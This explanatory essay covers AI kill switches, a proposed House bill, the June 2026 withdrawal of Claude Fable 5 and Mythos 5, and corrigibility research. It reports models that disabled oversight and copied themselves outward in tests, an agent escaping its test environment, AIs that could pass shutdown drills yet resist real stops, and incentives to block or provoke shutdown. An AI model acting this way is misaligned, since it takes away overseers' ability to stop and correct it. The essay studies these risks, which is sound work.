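Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology explain that people can interrupt an AI system at several levels, from the chips and buildings it runs on to the software and network connections through which it acts. Someone other than the developer may control the switch at a given level. Each level also has narrow and broad options. A network operator can block one address or cut the connections between many, and a data centre can disconnect a single chip or the whole building.

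The right level depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the company can restrict that person's access. If an agent has escaped from its test environment without the company's knowledge, different organizations may have to take several broader measures to stop it. Before ordering anything, officials have to find out where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it has worked. Preparing a contact list in advance would save them time during the emergency.

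The House bill deals mainly with companies that offer models to others. That is enough while a model runs only on computers the company controls. If the company has published the weights, other people can run copies that the company cannot switch off. The bill leaves this problem to the rule-makers, who must take into account how companies make their weights available.

Feldgoise and colleagues compare AI kill switches to the safety instrumented systems in refineries and chemical plants. Those systems bring the process itself to a safe state, but switching off a model leaves each customer's process in whatever state it was in.

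The cost to customers depends heavily on backups:

daily cost = customers × share without a working backup × loss per customer per day

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 businesses rely on a model, 5% of them have no working backup, and each of those loses $200,000 a day in a shutdown. The shutdown then costs 10,000 × 0.05 × $200,000 = $100 million a day. Under the House bill, economic damage caused by an AI system counts as an incident once it reaches that one-day total. If only 0.5% lacked a backup, the cost would be $10 million a day. Officials who know that most customers have backups can order a halt earlier and on weaker evidence, because a false alarm does less harm.

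### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the June withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
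| 12 June | The government restricts access, and Anthropic switches both models off |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for some American organizations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the restrictions |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those employed by Anthropic, from accessing the two models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

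A restriction on some users became a halt for all of them because the company could not apply it only to those users. The House bill's requirement that companies be able to suspend particular users could lead to the same problem when a company cannot tell which users an order covers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality.

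Users had almost no notice. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on a Friday and that the company had to disable the models "abruptly". Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that they were off before midnight, so even a customer who had heard about the order immediately would have had less than seven hours to prepare.

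Whether customers' software kept working depended partly on how they had written it. LLM Gateway, a service that passes requests on to models from several companies, announced that requests naming Fable 5 would return an error and that its automatic routing would skip the model. A program set to use only Fable 5 would therefore have failed until somebody changed it, while one that used automatic routing could keep running. LLM Gateway suggested Claude Opus 4.8 as a replacement. It attributed the pause to a "usage-policy matter" with its supplier, so the connection with the government's order is likely but not certain.

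Customers do not seem to have published accounts of what they lost because of the withdrawal. Another law firm, Steptoe, concluded in *The Weekly Inference* that nothing critical should depend on a single model.

### Falling back on other models

Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available, as did its competitors' models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the strongest model that developers could still use, according to The Next Web's *Fable 5 was beating GPT 5.5 on every major benchmark*. Most customers could switch to another model rather than do the work by hand, so the withdrawal tested rollback much more than human takeover.

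The withdrawal was an easy test even of rollback, because the models had been out for only three days. A business that adopted Fable 5 on the Tuesday had managed without it the day before. Its staff had hardly had time to lose skills or to build much that only Fable 5 could run.

A withdrawal after a year of use would be harder. Suppose a company gives its AI 1,000 tasks a day, and the new model completes 950 and leaves 50 for the staff. If the company has to return to an older model that can complete only 800, the staff will have 200 tasks a day, four times as many as before. They will have to take over 150 tasks that the new model had been doing, which they may be out of practice at or may never have done.

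According to Anthropic, the replacements also shared the weakness that had led to the withdrawal. It reported that many less capable models could find the software flaws described in Amazon's report, and that all the models it tested, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could reproduce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. If the findings are right, a government that applied the same standard to every model would have withdrawn the replacements too.

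A competitor's model is therefore an independent backup if one company fails, but not necessarily if one government decides to restrict access. Around the same time, the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). A customer that could not tolerate losing both companies' models would need a backup that the same order would not affect, such as conventional software or staff who still know how to do the work.

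Fable 5 came back with a stricter filter, which Anthropic had trained and says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. When the filter blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. A company that had tested its software with the original Fable 5 could therefore receive some answers from an older model, so it had reason to repeat its tests before relying on the service again.

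Access to Mythos 5 returned more slowly. Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) reported around the end of June that access was still limited to roughly 100 approved American organizations.

### The dispute over who may order a stop

The House bill's sponsors argue that AI increasingly takes actions as well as answering questions, yet no law requires developers to keep a working means of intervening. They also point out in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) that the government had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June because it had no suitable power. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues that companies that can monitor and stop their agents will be able to sell them for riskier work. This is plausible, since a plant manager is unlikely to buy a controller that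 nobody can switch off.

However, the bill might not have covered the June case, because finding a way around a model's safeguards is not in itself one of the four kinds of incident. Nobody had interfered with a shutdown, and Anthropic had received no report of a bypass that led to harm. As far as anyone has reported, the model had not hidden anything from its monitors. A person had got around the safeguards, not a model pursuing its own goal. The bill would let CISA revise which companies and systems are covered, but does not explicitly let the agency add kinds of incident. If the same discovery were made again, the government might have to go back to export controls.

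The June order also shows why people worry about abuse of such powers. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms, and some observers saw the export order as further punishment. Dean Ball, a policy expert who briefly served in the administration, could not tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Kahn also quotes the opposite view, that Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its models were. Bove (2026) called the settlement a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

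Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent legal process based on technical facts. It objected that the government's letter gave no details of the national security concern. The House bill would improve on this by requiring consultation, a proportionate response and a report to Congress.

The bill's appeals process is weaker. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary, who issued the order, to reconsider it. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and if the Secretary doesn't answer, the request is treated as refused. The order stays in force throughout. The company can also go to a federal appeals court, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. A stock exchange's circuit breaker leaves much less room for abuse, because the exchange publishes the thresholds in advance and the pause applies to everybody.

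A mistaken order could be expensive. Anthropic said that Fable 5 had been available to hundreds of millions of people, and argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt the release of new models. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, thought the order would make investors doubt whether American AI companies were a safe investment. The House bill offers no compensation to a company or its customers if an order is mistaken.

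The other objection is that a kill switch may not work when it is most needed. Anthropic showed that a company can switch off a model in an evening if it is willing to obey and controls access to the model. The bill's supporters also worry about much harder cases. One of them, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which works on AI risks, points to controlled tests in which advanced models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Switching off the company's own service would not stop a copy running elsewhere. Officials would have to find the copy and persuade whoever controlled those servers to shut it down.

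## Where the comparison between plants and general-purpose AI fails

A kill switch for a general-purpose AI resembles a plant's emergency stop, but the systems they shut down are very different. Some of these differences make human fallback harder with AI, and others make it easier.

### Tasks without a fence

Engineers can work out a safe state for the distillation column in advance because its physics is known, they can list every valve and sensor, and a fence surrounds the site. Once an operator has closed the steam and feed valves, only a few things can still happen inside the column, and engineers can calculate all of them.

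Nobody can draw up such a list for an AI agent with a web browser, an email account and a company credit card, because its next task may involve systems that nobody considered when giving it access. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues imagine an AI that is told to shut down halfway through constructing a building. Letting go of the heavy machinery at once could hurt people nearby, but taking down the structure first would require parts of the AI to keep running for hours or days.

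An agent that stops partway can leave even a modest task in many states. If the task involves 20 outside systems, and the work in each may be finished or half-finished, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. The cooling controller with 12 settings had more combinations than that, but it had the same 12 settings every day, while the systems an agent works with change with every task.

This difference puts AI at a disadvantage, though designers can reduce it. If people can undo each action separately, 20 recovery procedures cover all million combinations. A company can also restrict the agent to a few accounts and a low spending limit. This makes the agent more like a plant but also less valuable, because customers pay for a general agent to do jobs that nobody listed beforehand.

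### A machine that may avoid shutdown

An AI might deliberately resist being shut down, whereas a valve sticks open only because of a fault. Soares and colleagues start from the argument that almost any goal is easier to reach if the system pursuing it keeps running. A capable AI could therefore have a reason to prevent its own shutdown even if nobody had programmed it to protect itself. Some AI models have interfered with shutdown in controlled tests.

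Thorstad (2026) accepts those results in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* but doubts that they reveal much about catastrophes. No task in the most comprehensive study involved significant harm, and the behaviour that persisted after models were told to comply came largely from one of 13 models. Other researchers eliminated it in three leading models by making the instructions clearer. Thorstad wants evidence from cases where the request and the reasons for it are clear, and where continuing would be disastrous.

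Even a small chance that an AI would resist being shut down is a problem for the methods that plants use, because their calculations assume that safeguards fail by accident. An annual test of a shutdown valve tells operators about the rest of the year because the valve works the same way whether or not an inspector is present. But 29 successful drills in a row are evidence of a reliable fallback only if the AI behaves in a drill as it would in an emergency. An AI that could tell a drill from an emergency might pass every drill and still resist a real shutdown. This difference also counts against AI, though nobody can yet estimate by how much.

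### Answers that people can check

Checking a piece of work is often easier than producing it. A hospital manager may need days to draw up a staff rota that suits everyone, but a colleague can see within minutes whether anybody is assigned two shifts at once.

A striking recent case is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it in November 2026. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Lean's community certified it as correct after several independent checks. Other mathematicians could therefore confirm a result that none of them had been able to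 produce.

The ability to check finished work counts strongly in AI's favour, because people who can do this do not need to take over. If a proof fails the check, they reject it and lose only time and computing power. Operators of a running plant can test some valve movements beforehand on a good simulator, but otherwise they may learn whether a movement was right only after it has taken effect.

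A computer check still needs an exact statement of what people want. The computer confirms that the steps lead to the conclusion, but people have to confirm that the conclusion is the one they meant. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in a line or two, but a good way to run a hospital department is much harder to specify. Even the facility managers in the cooling trials had never written down all their limits precisely. So checking is a good substitute for human fallback in mathematics and parts of programming, but a poor one in jobs where people recognize a bad result only when they see it.

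### Work that can wait

Much office work can also wait, like the loan applications that a bank can leave in a queue for a day. This favours AI as well, though the advantage shrinks as a company runs its system closer to capacity:

days to clear the backlog = unprocessed work ÷ spare capacity per day

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims a day and its AI fails for five days, leaving a backlog of 5,000. If the repaired AI can process 2,000 claims a day, it has 1,000 to spare and catches up in five days. If it can process only 1,250, catching up takes 20 days. The 25 days from failure to recovery may be too long for some customers, such as a family waiting for money to repair a roof. A company that saves money by buying less spare capacity reduces its margin, much as an optimizer does when it runs a column closer to flooding.

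### Designing an AI that accepts a stop

Engineers give a plant a shutdown system and do not have to worry about the plant's motives. Theorists of AI shutdown have mostly worked on motives. Soares and colleagues set out five requirements for an AI with a shutdown button:

- It shuts down when somebody presses the button.
- It does not try to prevent a press.
- It does not try to cause one.
- Any other AI it creates also obeys the button.
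- Otherwise, it does its normal job.

The obvious method is to give the AI one score for its normal work and another for shutting down when someone presses a button. Suppose the work is worth 100 points and shutting down is worth 60. The AI then loses 40 points with each press, so it has a reason to block the button. If shutting down is worth 130, it has a reason to provoke a press, perhaps by doing something alarming.

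Soares and colleagues therefore examine a scheme that compensates the AI so that it expects the same score whether or not someone presses the stop button. This removes the simplest motives for interfering, but it has two odd effects. The AI acts as if nobody will ever press the button, so it will not accept even a slight delay to make its construction machinery respond to a stop. It also has a reason to press the button itself after bad news. Suppose it earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The compensation for a press therefore rises to 10, and the AI expects 10 points however the coin lands.

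None of the proposals by Soares and colleagues for a shutdown button met all five requirements. The researchers also assumed that somebody had already defined a safe shutdown, which they admitted was unrealistic. Plant engineers spend much of their effort on that definition. The omission is understandable, because the button was a simple model of correction in general and they did not expect to attach one to a real machine, but it leaves a large gap for anyone who wants to apply the theory.

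Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, study what a machine learns from repeated interruptions. In a simplified version of their example, a robot earns 1 point for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting one indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. If interrupted trips earn nothing, outdoor work averages 0.5 points, so the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended.

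Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to keep the interruptions from affecting what the robot learns. Some learning methods already do this because they estimate the value of the best action available, even when the robot had to do something else. Others need a small change. The guarantee is that the bias disappears in the long run. Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether this guarantee could easily extend to policy-search methods, a family that includes common ways of training language models.

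Here too, people have to supply the safe response in advance, such as backing away from a cliff or stopping all movement. Orseau and Armstrong leave scheduled interruptions to future work. An AI that knew it would stop at 2 a.m. should first put its current tasks in order, which they suggest may need a completely different solution. Putting the tasks in order would also help the operator who takes them over.

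### The off-switch game with a cost of stopping

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how uncertainty could give an AI a reason to let a person switch it off. In the paper's model, a robot's objective is to do what is best for a person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. If the person knows the action's value and chooses correctly, the robot never does worse by proposing the action first. The person would switch it off only if the action would do harm, so the robot has no reason to disable the switch.

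The game gives shutdown a value of zero. This is only a choice of where to start counting, like measuring height from sea level, and the paper does not claim that stopping is harmless. But it makes the cost of stopping easy to forget. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. Letting an informed person decide is worth more, but how much more depends on the cost of stopping:

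| Cost of stopping | Value if the person decides | Gain over acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0 = 6 | 8 |
| 15 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 0 | 2 |
| 25 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 | 0 |

In the last row, the person knows that the action is harmful and lets it continue anyway, because losing 20 is better than losing 25. The button works, the person understands the situation perfectly, and having the button makes no difference. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare asking with the better of acting and switching off, which would make the first gain 6 and leave the others unchanged.)

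People also make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, and stopping costs c, which is less than 20, the gain becomes

gain = 0.4 (1 − e)(20 − c) − 0.6 e (10 + c)

If a person errs 1 time in 10, the gain from having them there falls from 8 to 6.6 when stopping causes no loss, and from 2 to 0.3 when stopping causes a loss of 15. In the second case, a person who errs more than about 12% of the time does more harm than good. The conventional failure rate for a plant operator is also 1 in 10, which would only just be acceptable.

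The argument that a well-meaning AI will leave its off switch alone is weaker when the operator may misjudge when to use it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. An operator who faces settings that nobody has ever run by hand is a much milder case of the same problem. Even a well-meaning AI has more reason to act without asking when a mistaken stop would do more harm.

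Later papers weaken the argument further. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites work by Garber and colleagues showing that private information can lead even an AI with the right goals to resist shutdown. For example, an optimizer might have evidence that an alarm came from a faulty sensor, while the operator sees only the alarm. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the original result assumes an AI that is already trying to serve the person's interests, which nobody knows how to guarantee.

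Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, come closer to how a plant engineer thinks. They observe that an AI can obey every command and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, because nobody will order a shutdown that does too much harm. In the table, this would move the person from the second row to the third. So besides obedience, they require that people can always stop the AI without being worse off on average than some neutral level. One of their examples is an AI running an electricity network, where simply switching it off might be dangerous. Ideally, they write, a shutdown would end the AI's influence and responsibly return control to the user.

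That is nearly the definition of a good handover. But their guarantee also requires a person to ask for a shutdown every time it is needed, which someone who has watched a quiet display for more than half an hour may well not do. Their proposed method for meeting the conditions also requires knowing what the person values, and they acknowledge that an AI that knew this could simply act on it.

The theory still does not routinely account for the losses caused by stopping an AI. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the task. This assumption suits a research model in a laboratory better than an AI running a water network.

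### Whether people will still press the button

The losses from shutting down a plant change slowly, and its owner can usually estimate them. Switching off a general-purpose AI can cause greater losses each year as more people use it for more things and give up other ways of doing them. People disagree about how much this threatens human control.

Many designers believe that AI can do more on its own without people losing control. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, argues that systems can act independently in some situations while people keep the final authority. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, would divide authority by risk. An AI could handle routine data entry alone, moderate online content under supervision, and only assist in surgery. They judge control by whether a person's choice changes the outcome. For instance, if a doctor rejects an AI's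 diagnosis, the system must act on the correction.

Designers who apply this test should accept trials that could prove them wrong, in which people intervene under realistic conditions and researchers measure whether the outcome improves in time. Xu lists fading manual skills and loss of awareness among the risks of AI, so this position does not ignore Bainbridge. It is strongest where people can still judge the work, as a doctor often can, and weaker for a superhuman optimizer, because an operator may have full authority to change a setting but no good basis for choosing another.

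In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that competition will erode human control even if no AI seeks power. They expect companies with strict human oversight to lose business to companies that let AI decide more. Companies and workers would also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, which would make it harder to do without the AI later. Rules that limit AI may slow this down, but the more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it.

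It is reasonable to infer from Kulveit and colleagues' argument that shutdown will become too costly to use, though they do not say so. A company that has dismissed its claims staff and let its old software lapse has made shutting down its AI more costly, even if the AI never resists.

As evidence, they propose tracking measures over time, including the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the amount of money AI spends without supervision, and the complexity of new laws. Rising figures would support their concern, although a company can delegate many decisions and still keep a good backup. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. People could use a long interruption to rebuild their skills and backups. The June 2026 withdrawal of two models provides little evidence either way,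 because customers had used them for only three days.

Another approach relies less on a person's decision in an emergency and more on limits that people set beforehand and proof that the AI stays within them. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) works toward this with a version of the off-switch game in which the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. It shows that a small set of goals is enough to guarantee that the AI accepts correction in a single round, and then extends the approach to several rounds.

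Supporters of this approach would accept a proof with clearly stated assumptions, plus evidence that those assumptions hold in the real system. One counterexample would refute the proof, so this position is easier to test than the other two. But the proof covers only what its definitions cover, and in this paper the off switch counts as working if a person's command leaves the AI off, whatever happens to the plant it was running.

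Safety guarantees can also make an AI less useful. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has worked on AI that neither prevents nor causes its own shutdown, and others have trained simple agents to have no preference about how long they run. Thorstad describes a small game in which such an agent collects coins and can press a button for extra time. An ordinary agent presses the button whenever the extra time brings more coins, but the indifferent agent presses it only about half the time, however many coins it would gain. Thorstad considers this a large sacrifice for a problem whose seriousness is still unproven. The loss of usefulness may be justified for an AI that runs a power grid, but few people would accept it for one that sorts invoices.

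All three groups could learn from a repeated experiment in which a company switches off its AI in one department for a week each year and records what the stop cost and what the staff managed to do. Suppose the AI could do harm worth 20, as in the game, and a stop costs 10 in the first year. If the cost grows by 20% a year, it passes 20 after four years, and from then on nobody would have a reason to press the button. If the cost stays level, the designers have a good case, but if it rises, the company must either pay for a backup or have limits that work without anyone stopping the AI.
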